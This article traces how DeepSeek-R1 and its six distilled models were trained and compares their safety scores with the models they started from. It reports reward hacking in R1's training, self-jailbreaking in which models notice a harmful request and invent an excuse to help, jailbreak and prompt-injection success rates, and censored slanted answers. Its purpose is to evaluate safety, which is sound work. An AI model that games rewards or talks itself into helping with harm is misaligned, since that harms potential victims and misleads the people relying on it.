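# Inherited and removed values in DeepSeek-R1's distilled and modified versions

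## Which model each R1 version descends from

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that before its final answer it writes a chain of thought, where it tries out steps and corrects them. R1 has open weights, meaning that DeepSeek published its 671 billion parameters (the numbers set in training, also called weights) under a licence that lets anyone run the model on their own machines, alter it and publish the result. At the same time, DeepSeek released six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by training existing Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta on about 800,000 pieces of text produced with R1. This technique is called distillation, and R1 is called the teacher.

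Other developers have since altered these models, some to make them refuse harmful requests again and others to remove the Chinese state's political line from their answers. Checking whether an altered version has gained or lost a value starts with finding the right model to compare it with. "Values" here means only what an outsider can observe: which questions a model refuses and what position it takes on those it answers.

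### From V3-Base to R1

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to answer as an assistant or to decline anything. Post-training covers all later training and uses two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An instruct model has been trained by these methods to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

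R1's root is DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model. DeepSeek's own account of the training comes from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. V3-Base learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English, and its training text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so traces of another developer's assistant may sit even in the root. DeepSeek also made an instruct model from V3-Base, called DeepSeek-V3. R1 does not descend from V3's weights, though V3 supplied or rewrote a good deal of R1's training text. The path from V3-Base to R1 has four stages:

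1. DeepSeek trained a side model, R1-Zero, from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards only for correct answers and correct format. R1-Zero solved hard problems, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek collected correct solutions from it, had V3 and human annotators tidy them, and fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand such examples.
2. Reinforcement learning followed, on problems whose answers a rule can check, with an added reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language.
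3. DeepSeek used the resulting checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training) to write reasoning samples, added other material, and fine-tuned on the total of about 800,000.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed reasoning problems with general requests. Harmlessness entered the reward here for the first time.

For that last round DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts, each with an answer labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. This model scored the whole response, chain of thought included, whereas the reward model for helpfulness looked only at the final answer. The scores work by comparison. R1 wrote a group of 16 answers to each question, and the training signal for answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ was

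$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

so an answer gained only by beating the others in its group, and a question to which all 16 answers were equally safe taught R1 nothing about safety. The training set held about 12,000 questions on harmlessness, against 66,000 on helpfulness. Guo and colleagues brought in these general questions and their reward models only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against a reward model led to reward hacking, in which the model finds ways to score well without getting better. R1's reinforcement learning for harmlessness was therefore brief.

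Accounts differ on which weights the third stage started from. Guo and colleagues write in their list of training settings that DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base in both supervised stages, and their account is preferable because they ran the training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, instead describes the fine-tuning on 800,000 samples as a continuation from the stage 2 checkpoint. If Guo and colleagues are right, DeepSeek set aside the stage 2 weights and kept only the text that the checkpoint had written, so R1 is itself partly a product of distillation.

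### What the 800,000 samples contain

DeepSeek trained R1 and the six distilled models on the same samples, so the makeup of those samples affects what the smaller models could have picked up from R1. The counts and average lengths below are DeepSeek's, and the shares are calculated from them.

| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of samples | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
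| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| Science (STEM) | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% | 100% |

For the reasoning samples, DeepSeek generated several answers per problem with the stage 2 checkpoint and kept only the correct ones. It also discarded chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. The remaining samples cover writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. For these, DeepSeek reused parts of V3's supervised data, and for some tasks it had V3 write a chain of thought before the answer. Simple queries, such as greetings, got no chain of thought.

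The breakdown has no category for safety or politics. The data may still include refusals and official positions, most plausibly in the general samples (6 percent of the text) and the part taken from V3, but DeepSeek does not say how many. Guo and colleagues announce a release of the data but print a placeholder where the address should be.

DeepSeek describes the samples as generated with R1, but it also reports that the reasoning samples came from the stage 2 checkpoint and much of the rest from V3. Both predate the last round of reinforcement learning. Taken literally, this means the distilled models never learned from the outputs of the finished R1, the only version trained with a safety reward.

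### The six distilled models and their starting models

DeepSeek fine-tuned each starting model on the 800,000 samples for two to three passes. Guo and colleagues state that they used only supervised training. They expected reinforcement learning to improve the distilled models substantially, but they left it to other researchers because they wanted to show what distillation could do by itself. The distilled models therefore did not go through R1's harmlessness stage, and they were not trained on text from it.

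| Distilled model | Starting model | Type of starting model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | pretrained, specialised in mathematics |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pretrained, specialised in mathematics |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | pretrained |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | pretrained |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | pretrained |
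| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruct |

The paper and the model card, the description that DeepSeek publishes with the weights, list the same starting models. Whether each one is a base or an instruct model is inferred from its name. Alibaba and Meta add "Instruct" to the names of their instruct models, and DeepSeek uses that suffix only for the 70B version's starting model. The card's licence section also gives the 8B version's starting model as "Llama3.1-8B-Base", which leaves little doubt that it is a base model.

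Several other sources disagree with DeepSeek about the base models. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), from the telecommunications company China Unicom, names an instruct model as the base of all six distilled models. NVIDIA, which hosts the 8B model, gives its base as Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The card *DeepSeek-R1: Optimized for AMD ROCm*, which despite its title describes the 7B distilled model, gives the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B as the base, where DeepSeek gives the mathematical one. Some of the disagreement may come from the word "base". In DeepSeek's tables, the "base model" is the checkpoint the training started from, which for one of the six is an instruct model, whereas elsewhere in the field "base" usually means pretrained.

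DeepSeek's table is the better evidence, since none of the other sources trained the models or gives a reason for departing from it. According to DeepSeek, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B both come from Qwen2.5-14B but had different post-training. If the instruct model refuses more, the gap reflects that difference and isn't evidence that distillation destroyed safety. Only the 70B model can be compared with its instruct version to show what distillation changed.

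Anyone can check DeepSeek's account of which model it started from, because all the checkpoints concerned are public. Let *B* be the weights of the pretrained model, *B* + *u* those of the instruct model and *B* + *v* those of the distilled model, where *u* and *v* are the changes made by each training. If the two trainings moved the weights in largely unrelated directions, the squared distance from the distilled model to the instruct model is about |*u*|² + |*v*|², which is more than the |*v*|² that separates it from the pretrained model. If DeepSeek had started from the instruct model, the distilled model would be closer to the instruct model than to the pretrained one. The comparison should leave out the layers tied to the vocabulary, because DeepSeek says it slightly changed the tokenizers, which split text into tokens.

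### Two sources of values and two kinds of refusal

A distilled model can take its values from its starting model or from its teacher, R1. The starting model's values come from pretraining and, for the 70B model, also from Meta's safety training. R1's values are passed on through the samples used to train the distilled model. When a Qwen-based distilled model gives Beijing's position on Taiwan, that answer could come from either source, because Qwen is a Chinese model too. The source is easier to identify in the two Llama-based models, because their starting models came from an American company.

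Tests also have to distinguish between two kinds of refusal. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) separates them by comparing R1 with reference models from other developers, including OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. It calls a refusal global censorship, or more plainly a safety refusal, when all the models decline. When only R1 declines or gives a slanted answer, it calls this local censorship, or more plainly political censorship. For example, every major model refuses a request for hacking methods, which is a safety refusal. An example of political censorship is R1's response when asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. It left its chain of thought empty and replied that it could not answer, while models from outside China answer the question with facts.

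A model may refuse a prompt about China because the request is harmful, not because the topic is politically sensitive. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83 percent of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, because many asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting. For their own collection, they discarded every prompt that any of three reference models flagged as unsafe, then kept only those that R1 censored, which left about 10,030 English prompts. R1 answered 97.3 percent of these with a stock statement favourable to China and openly refused only 2.7 percent, so a test that counts only refusals would miss nearly all of the censorship. The method depends on the choice of reference models. If one of them were Chinese, some censorship now classed as local would appear to be global.

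In both types of censored reply, the chain of thought was empty. DeepSeek's model card lists this behaviour, called thought suppression, as a performance problem. DeepSeek reports there that the R1 models tend to skip their reasoning on "certain queries", and advises users to force every response to open with the marker that begins the chain of thought. Anyone testing for censorship should record whether they followed that advice, since it interferes with the behaviour they are testing.

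DeepSeek's own rules do not separate safety from politics in this way. Its online service uses a keyword list to flag risky conversations, which V3 then reviews against eleven standards. One standard forbids advice on making weapons and drugs, and another requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". This filter is not part of R1's weights. On 1,120 test questions that Guo and colleagues wrote, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2 percent of the time without the filter and 8.5 percent with it. A tester can therefore learn little about a downloaded copy from results on DeepSeek's website.

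### The family tree

Indentation below marks descent by weights: each model started from the checkpoint above it.

- DeepSeek-V3-Base (December 2024)
  - DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), DeepSeek's instruct model
  - R1-Zero (January 2025), reinforcement learning only
  - DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025)
    - R1 1776 (February 2025), retrained by the search company Perplexity to remove political censorship
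    - DeepSeek-R1-Safe (March 2025), China Unicom's safety-tuned version
- Five pretrained Qwen and Llama models, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct
  - The six DeepSeek-R1-Distill models (January 2025)
    - Safety-tuned versions of all six (March 2025), also from China Unicom
    - Quantized copies, which store the weights at lower numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run
  - OpenR1 Distill 7B (2025), an independent re-creation of the 7B distilled model

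Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* reproduces the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's 7B model but does not descend from it. Hugging Face trained a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which DeepSeek also started from, on different, publicly available data. OpenR1 Distill 7B has none of DeepSeek's weights, so a finding about one model does not carry over to the other.

These named versions have descendants of their own. Perplexity's *R1 1776* page on Hugging Face lists the model as one of 285 fine-tunes of its parent, and counts 11 further fine-tunes, 12 quantized versions and one merge (a blend of several models' weights) made from it. Uploaders declare these links themselves in the model card's "base_model" field. In LM Studio's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B GGUF*, a quantized copy, the field points to DeepSeek's 7B model, and DeepSeek's table lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B as that model's base. The field is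 a good place to start, but because of the errors in other companies' cards, each link is worth tracing back to whoever did the training.

In August 2025, DeepSeek replaced R1 in its own services with DeepSeek-V3.1, a single model for both reasoning and ordinary chat. It has released newer generations since.

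## Comparing a distilled model's safety with that of the model it started from

A single model's safety score does not show whether training changed the model's safety. Zhang and colleagues, the China Unicom team, cite a test in which Robust Intelligence (a Cisco subsidiary) and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and all 50 succeeded. That is a bad result, but it doesn't show that R1 became less safe in training, because there is no matching score for the pretrained model it came from. Similarly, a claim that a distilled model is "less safe than its parent" requires scores on the same test for both the distilled model and the model whose weights DeepSeek started from.

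### Choosing the comparison model

The 70B distilled model is the only one that started from an instruct model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It is therefore the only one for which a lower safety score than the corresponding instruct model's means that distillation made the model less safe.

Comparing one of the other five with an instruct model of the same family and size mixes two effects. Let *S* be the share of harmful prompts to which a model responds safely, and let *B*, *I* and *D* stand for the pretrained model, the instruct model and the distilled model. Then

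$$S_D - S_I = (S_D - S_B) - (S_I - S_B)$$

Here *S*_D − *S*_B is the change that distillation made, and *S*_I − *S*_B is the improvement that Alibaba or Meta achieved with its own post-training, in a model that the distilled one does not descend from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pretrained model responds safely to 20 percent of the prompts, the instruct model to 70 percent and the distilled model to 45 percent. The distilled model is 25 points below the instruct model and 25 points above the pretrained model it started from. A tester who compared it only with the instruct model would report a drop, although distillation made it safer. Without a figure for *S*_B, a tester can't tell from the gap between the distilled and instruct models whether distillation made the model more or less safe.

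The comparison with an instruct model is still useful. A company choosing between Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B needs to know which one refuses more, regardless of how each model's weights were produced.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the same starting models as DeepSeek for the 7B and 8B versions and notes that no safety training is documented for either. In the Huawei study *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Li, Zhen and colleagues describe the 14B and 32B versions as built on non-instruct Qwen models. Both teams may have relied on DeepSeek's table, so this is weak confirmation.

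Measuring *S*_B takes some care because a pretrained model may continue a harmful question with more questions or wander off the subject, and a judge that counts every useless reply as safe would give the model credit for these replies. A tester can limit the problem by giving both models each prompt in the same question-and-answer format and sorting the replies into refusals, harmful answers and replies that are neither.

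### Prompts, judge and scoring

The test needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful prompts alone. A common choice is XSTest, which has 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that the 7B distilled model refused 1.6 percent of the safe prompts, while two versions that other developers had retrained for safety refused 41.2 and 36.4 percent.

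Most researchers have another language model judge the thousands of responses and check a sample by hand. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed comparison of the 70B distilled model with its starting model, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The researchers also labelled four models' responses to 60 prompts themselves, and GPT-4o agreed with 96.7 percent of the 240 labels, or all but eight. They reported agreement separately for o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, but combined the other three models, so the check does not establish that GPT-4o treated Llama and the distilled model alike. With 60 responses per model, five mistakes in the same direction would shift one model's score by eight percentage points, so the check gives more reason to trust large gaps between models than small ones. GPT-4o also sometimes marked empty responses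 as unsafe. This can make reasoning models in particular look less safe, because they give no answer if they reach their length limit while still reasoning.

Li and colleagues count a reasoning model's response as safe only if its chain of thought and its answer are both safe. They tested four Qwen and GLM models that can run with or without a chain of thought. On one set of harmful prompts, 9.3 percent of responses were unsafe without a chain of thought. With it, 10.8 percent of answers and 16.3 percent of whole responses were unsafe. Using a chain of thought therefore raised the unsafe rate by 1.5 points when only the answers were scored, and by 7.0 points when the whole responses were. A tester should report both scores, and should compare the answer alone with the instruct model's answer before drawing any conclusion about refusals.

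Finally, a gap between two models may be due to chance in the selection of prompts. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' safe shares on *n* prompts, and the samples are independent, the 95 percent margin on the gap is approximately

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

### The 70B distilled model against Llama 3.3

Zhou and colleagues ran both models through four sets of harmful prompts. AirBench covers 314 kinds of risk taken from government regulations and company policies. The MITRE test contains requests for help with cyberattacks, one for each of 377 techniques in a public catalogue. The code interpreter test checks whether a model will write or run malicious code when it has a tool for executing programs. In the phishing test, the model plays an attacker who tries to deceive a second model over several turns, and a conversation counts as safe only if the first model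 never attacks.

Zhou and colleagues also ran two tests of resistance to manipulation. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's safety training. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in the model's input to override its assigned task. They report the share of these attacks that succeeded. The table below shows the share that failed, so that a higher number is safer throughout. The gaps and margins are calculated from their figures.

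| Test | Prompts | Llama 3.3, % safe | 70B distilled model, % safe | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 5,694 | 52.9 | 46.0 | −6.9 ± 1.8 |
| MITRE | 377 | 27.1 | 22.3 | −4.8 ± 6.1 |
| Code interpreter | 500 | 70.4 | 43.2 | −27.2 ± 5.9 |
| Phishing | 200 | 4.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 810 | 17.9 | 25.4 | +7.5 ± 4.0 |
| Prompt injection | 251 | 74.9 | 61.0 | −13.9 ± 8.1 |

For AirBench, the sum under the root is (0.529 × 0.471 + 0.460 × 0.540) / 5,694. Its square root is 0.0093, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.8 points. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because prompts about the same kind of risk are similar and so provide less information than independent ones. But the margin would have to be almost four times as wide for the interval to include zero.

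The gap on the MITRE test is smaller than its margin of error, so it could be due to chance. The full test has 1,000 prompts, but Zhou and colleagues used only one per technique to save computing costs. If they had used all 1,000 and found the same shares of safe responses, the margin of error would have been 3.8 points, small enough to distinguish the gap from chance.

The formula is also conservative here, because it doesn't account for both models receiving the same prompts. A paired test does, using the number of prompts on which the models differ. Llama responded safely to 102 of the 377 MITRE prompts and the distilled model to 84, a difference of 18. If the two models' results were unrelated, they would differ on about 141 prompts. The actual number is probably lower, since one model was made from the other. If it were below about 85, the confidence interval for the difference would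 exclude zero after all. Checking this requires both models' results on each prompt.

The margin formula does not work for phishing, because one of the scores is zero. Llama was safe in eight of 200 conversations and the distilled model in none. If the two models were equally safe, the chance of a split at least this lopsided would be about 0.7 percent, so the difference is probably real. It matters little in practice, because Llama attacked in 96 percent of conversations.

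Most of the decline in safety on the code interpreter test came from three of its five categories, each with 100 prompts. The share of malicious responses rose from 19 to 66 percent for attacks on other machines through the interpreter, from 24 to 68 percent for actions after a break-in, and from 41 to 77 percent for social engineering (deceiving people to get access). The increases for gaining extra rights on a machine and escaping from an isolated environment were 7 and 2 points, well within the margin of error for 100 prompts. On AirBench, the distilled model did worse in 13 of 16 broad categories, by as much as 35 points for security risks, but it did 11 points better on hate and toxicity. An average over categories therefore depends partly on how many prompts the designers wrote for each.

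Zhou and colleagues conclude that the distilled model was less safe than the original in all their tests, but their jailbreak result contradicts this. The jailbreaks succeeded against the distilled model 74.6 percent of the time and against the original, Llama 3.3, 82.1 percent of the time. Elsewhere they report that the distilled model responded safely to 28.7 percent of these prompts, not the 25.4 percent implied by its failure rate, but either figure is better than Llama's. The distilled model did do worse on prompt injection, but only when the prompts openly tried to override its instructions. The failure rate on those prompts rose from 16 percent for Llama to 34 percent for the distilled model, while both models failed 58 percent of the time on instructions hidden in material such as web pages and emails.

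The same paper compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3. R1 did better on AirBench, responding safely to 51.6 percent of prompts compared with V3's 38.8 percent, but V3 did better on the code interpreter test, scoring 82.2 percent compared with R1's 49.6 percent. Because V3 and R1 were each derived from V3-Base, neither gap measures a change between a model and the one it started from.

### Harmless prompts, harmful detail and the chain of thought

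Zhou and colleagues used XSTest to check whether distillation had made the model less inclined to refuse prompts of any kind, which could explain a lower score on harmful ones. Llama 3.3 fully refused 2.4 percent of the safe prompts (6 of 250), and the distilled model refused 4.4 percent (11 of 250). The difference of 2.0 ± 3.2 points is compatible with no change. These results show no sign of a general drop in refusals, but Llama refused so few safe prompts that a drop would have been hard to detect.

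The safe share also does not measure how much an unsafe answer would help someone with bad intentions. On AirBench, Zhou and colleagues took only the questions that both models had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two reward models, which other researchers had trained to predict how people rate a response. Both reward models rated the distilled model's answers as more helpful. Because neither model answered these questions safely, a difference in how often they refuse cannot explain the result. Zhou and colleagues observed that reasoning models wrote more detailed and better structured answers. A reward model may reward structure itself, so the higher scores do not prove that the content was more dangerous.

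In the phishing conversations, the distilled model scored 1.96 out of 5 for skill in social engineering, and Llama scored 1.61. Llama 3.3 was also the grader, so if it favoured its own writing, the real difference would be larger.

This affects the refusal scores too. On AirBench, MITRE and the code interpreter test, Zhou and colleagues counted a response as safe if it contained nothing that would help the malicious request, so an incompetent attempt to comply counted as safe. The distilled model may have scored lower partly because it succeeded where Llama tried to comply and failed, particularly in code, where reasoning training improves ability most. Counting explicit refusals separately would show how much of the difference this explains.

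They also applied the judge to the chain of thought on its own. In the distilled model it was less safe than the answer on every set they checked:

| Test | Llama 3.3, answer, % safe | 70B distilled model, answer, % safe | 70B distilled model, chain of thought, % safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 52.9 | 46.0 | 40.4 |
| MITRE | 27.1 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 35.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 17.9 | 28.7 | 15.3 |

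Zhou and colleagues read the responses and found two patterns behind the difference. In the more serious one, the model worked out material useful for causing harm, noticed at the end that the request was illegal or unethical, and refused in its answer. In the other, it recognised the risk early and looked for a safer way to help, mentioning some related but general information.

Li and colleagues' rule requires both the chain of thought and the answer to be safe, so the distilled model's score cannot exceed that of its chain of thought. This changes two conclusions. On MITRE, the gap becomes at least 6.9 ± 6.0 points, which just excludes zero. On jailbreaks, the distilled model's advantage disappears. Which rule is appropriate depends on who can read the chain of thought. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can read all of it, so the stricter rule is more realistic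 for misuse of a downloaded copy. A company that hides the chain of thought from its customers has more reason to judge safety by the answer.

### All six distilled models in Chinese

Zhang and colleagues tested all six distilled models with CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese test with two parts. The multiple-choice part measures how accurately the model identifies risky content. In the open part, the model is asked risky questions, and a judge records whether it refuses, whether it responds responsibly by adding constructive guidance, and whether it says something harmful. The published percentages imply 1,567 multiple-choice questions and 463 open ones.

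Zhang and colleagues compared each distilled model with an instruct model. Each cell below gives the instruct model's score first and the distilled model's second, in percent.

| Distilled model | Accuracy | Responsible responses | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 49.2 → 47.1 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 44.7 → 50.8 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
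| Qwen 14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.7 → 50.5 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.3 → 52.7 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 50.3 → 53.8 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

On average, accuracy fell from 76.17 to 74.00 percent and responsible responses from 55.58 to 50.65 percent. (The instruct models' individual accuracies average 76.24, so the published mean is slightly too low.) Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation weakened safety, but harmful responses also fell, from 5.58 to 3.13 percent. More than half of that drop came from the 1.5B model, whose comparison model gave by far the most harmful responses.

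These averages include gains in accuracy for two of the six models, the 1.5B and the 8B. The 1.5B model gained 2.9 points, which is within its margin of 3.5, while the 8B model gained 7.3, well outside its margin of 3.1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese text among DeepSeek's training samples helped the 8B model because Llama, its base model, had been trained on little Chinese. If they are right, the test partly measures how well a model understands Chinese.

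Only the row for the 70B model compares a distilled model with its starting model. Multiple-choice accuracy fell by 4.9 ± 2.5 points, mostly because accuracy on discrimination questions dropped from 76.5 to 62.2 percent. On the open questions, responsible responses showed no clear change (up 3.5 ± 6.4 points), while harmful ones fell by 3.5 ± 2.8 points, from 32 responses to 16. So in Chinese, the distilled model was worse than its starting model at recognising risky content but somewhat less likely to produce it. Multiple-choice accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a model responds to a harmful request.

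The Qwen rows show clear gaps, particularly for 14B, but for the reason given above, these gaps do not measure a loss of safety. The test also follows Chinese standards, and its categories include inciting separatism as well as terrorism, violence and discrimination. A higher score can therefore reflect political censorship as well as safety refusals, so judging safety alone requires the results by category.

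### Later tests on more models

In the broadest later test, Li and colleagues put about 22,000 prompts to 32 open-weight models from 13 families. They judged each response by the majority of nine verdicts from an Alibaba safety classifier. The R1 distilled models were among the three most vulnerable families, and Li and colleagues report that these models consistently did worse than the ones they were built on.

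Li and colleagues' clearest example is again the 70B model. When they added manipulative text to a standard set of harmful prompts, 58.6 percent of the distilled model's responses were unsafe, compared with 7.9 percent of Llama's. Two features of the study's design exaggerate or blur this gap. Li and colleagues count an unsafe chain of thought as a failure, which can only hurt the distilled model, and they name Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the starting model, while DeepSeek names Llama 3.3. The gap of 51 points is probably too large for either to explain. It also limits what we can conclude from Zhou and colleagues' jailbreak test, in which the distilled model did better than Llama. The 70B model seems to resist some kinds of manipulation better than its starting model and others much worse.

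The pattern is less regular for the models built on pretrained Qwen checkpoints. Li and colleagues found that distillation improved the safety of the version based on Qwen2.5-32B against the same kind of manipulated prompt, but brought negligible improvement for those based on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also tested a later distilled model, built on Qwen3-8B, that DeepSeek released in May 2025. On another set of manipulated prompts, it gave unsafe responses 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Qwen3-8B. Under a stronger attack, the rates were almost equal, at 37.3 percent for the distilled model and 36.5 percent for Qwen3-8B. These results are hard to reconcile with the general statement that distilled models are consistently less safe.

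*Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a broader benchmark of 26 models, finds that reasoning models tend to be more fragile than ordinary language models when they face risks that arise from reasoning. This is a difference between two groups of models, so a claim about inheritance would require comparing distilled models with the models they started from.

### Which claim the data support

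The evidence supports a claim about only one of the six distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. This model responds unsafely to plainly worded harmful requests in English more often than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model it started from, and the difference is largest for malicious code. Zhou and colleagues compared the two models directly, and the margin of error for the difference excludes zero on the two largest sets of plainly worded prompts. The finding does not extend to every kind of jailbreak or to harmful responses in Chinese.

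At most, the other five can be called "less safe than the instruct model of the same size", and even that is true only for some models and measures. Showing that they lost safety requires scores for the pretrained models they came from. A tester can get these by running those checkpoints on the same prompts, in the same format and with the same judge.

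## Why distillation weakened safety and how it has been restored

The weak safety of the six distilled models needs two explanations because the models had different starting points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B began as an instruct model that refused most plainly harmful requests, and it lost some of those refusals in training. The other five began as pretrained models with no documented safety training, so the question is why distillation gave them fewer refusals than instruct models of the same size usually have.

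Four causes are plausible, and more than one may have contributed. The table pairs each with an experiment that would test it.

| Candidate cause | How it would work | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model without safety training | The model had few refusals to begin with | Distil into an instruct model. If it keeps refusing, the starting model mattered |
| Training data with few refusals, and no harmlessness stage afterwards | Nothing in the training showed or rewarded a refusal | Add safety examples to the same data and train again from the same checkpoint |
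| Forgetting | Training on harmless mathematics and code overwrote the weights behind refusals | Make the model answer without a chain of thought. If it has forgotten, it will still comply |
| Reasoning towards compliance | The model notices the harm, then finds reasons to help anyway | Make the model answer without a chain of thought. If reasoning is to blame, the refusals will return |

### The starting model and the training data

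If missing safety training fully explained the problem, a distilled model made from an instruct model would stay safe. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families with the instruct models they came from. The study included DeepSeek's 70B model and three distilled models that other developers had built from Qwen instruct models. It used StrongReject, a set of about 310 plainly worded harmful requests, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was a refusal.

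Those three models came from two Qwen instruct models, which each refused about 95 percent of the requests. After distillation, OpenThinker-7B refused 37 percent, OpenThinker-32B 46 percent and s1.1-32B 49 percent. The refusal rate of DeepSeek's 70B model fell much less, from 95.6 to 89.2 percent. Safety training in the starting model therefore doesn't guarantee that the distilled model will refuse.

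Having a safety-trained ancestor may still help a little. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested R1 and all six distilled models, using Meta's safety classifier Llama-Guard to judge the responses. On StrongReject, the share of safe responses rose fairly steadily with size, from 19.2 percent for the 1.5B model to 50.5 percent for the 32B and 55.3 percent for the 70B. The 70B is the only distilled model with a safety-trained ancestor, but its lead over the 32B was 4.8 ± 7.8 points, so it hardly stands out. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests wrapped in manipulative text, its lead was 10.0 ± 8.5 points, some of which may come from its larger size.

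The training data seem a more likely cause. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples were mostly mathematics and code, and its breakdown lists no safety category. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested the effect of training data on a smaller model, s1.1-7B, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 science and mathematics samples. Yong and Bach repeated the training from the original Qwen model with safety examples mixed in. Fifty examples were enough to bring refusals above 95 percent on safety tests, and the model reasoned as well as before. Learning to reason therefore did not remove the refusals by itself, and they disappeared only when the training data gave the model no occasion to refuse.

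This result does not transfer directly to DeepSeek's models. Fifty examples among about 1,000 is roughly 5 percent, which in DeepSeek's data would be about 40,000 samples. If the number of examples matters more than the share, far fewer would be enough. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on DeepSeek's data because the company has not published it.

The effect of the missing harmlessness stage is harder to assess. In Jiang and colleagues' test, R1, which went through that stage, responded safely to 84.7 percent of StrongReject prompts, well above any distilled model. But R1 is also almost ten times the size of the largest distilled model, and on WildJailbreak it scored 62.8 percent, slightly below the 70B model's 67.2. *DeepSeek-R1* rates R1's safety as moderate, comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that R1 is substantially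 less safe than DeepSeek-V3. A clean test would compare R1 with its checkpoint from just before the harmlessness stage, but as Zhao and colleagues point out, developers have not released such intermediate checkpoints.

### Forgetting and self-jailbreaking

Researchers knew before R1 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data unrelated to safety could weaken its refusals. Yong and Bach trace this finding to earlier work on ordinary instruct models, including a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues. The usual explanation is catastrophic forgetting. The new training changes weights that the old behaviour depended on, and the new data contains no examples calling for a refusal that would correct the change.

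Yong and Bach argue that a different process, which they call self-jailbreaking, occurs in reasoning models. The user makes a plainly harmful request without giving an excuse. In its chain of thought, the model recognises that the request is harmful, then makes up an excuse, for example that the user is probably a researcher or that the question is hypothetical, and goes on to help. Yong and Bach found this in DeepSeek's distilled models and in reasoning models from several other developers, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

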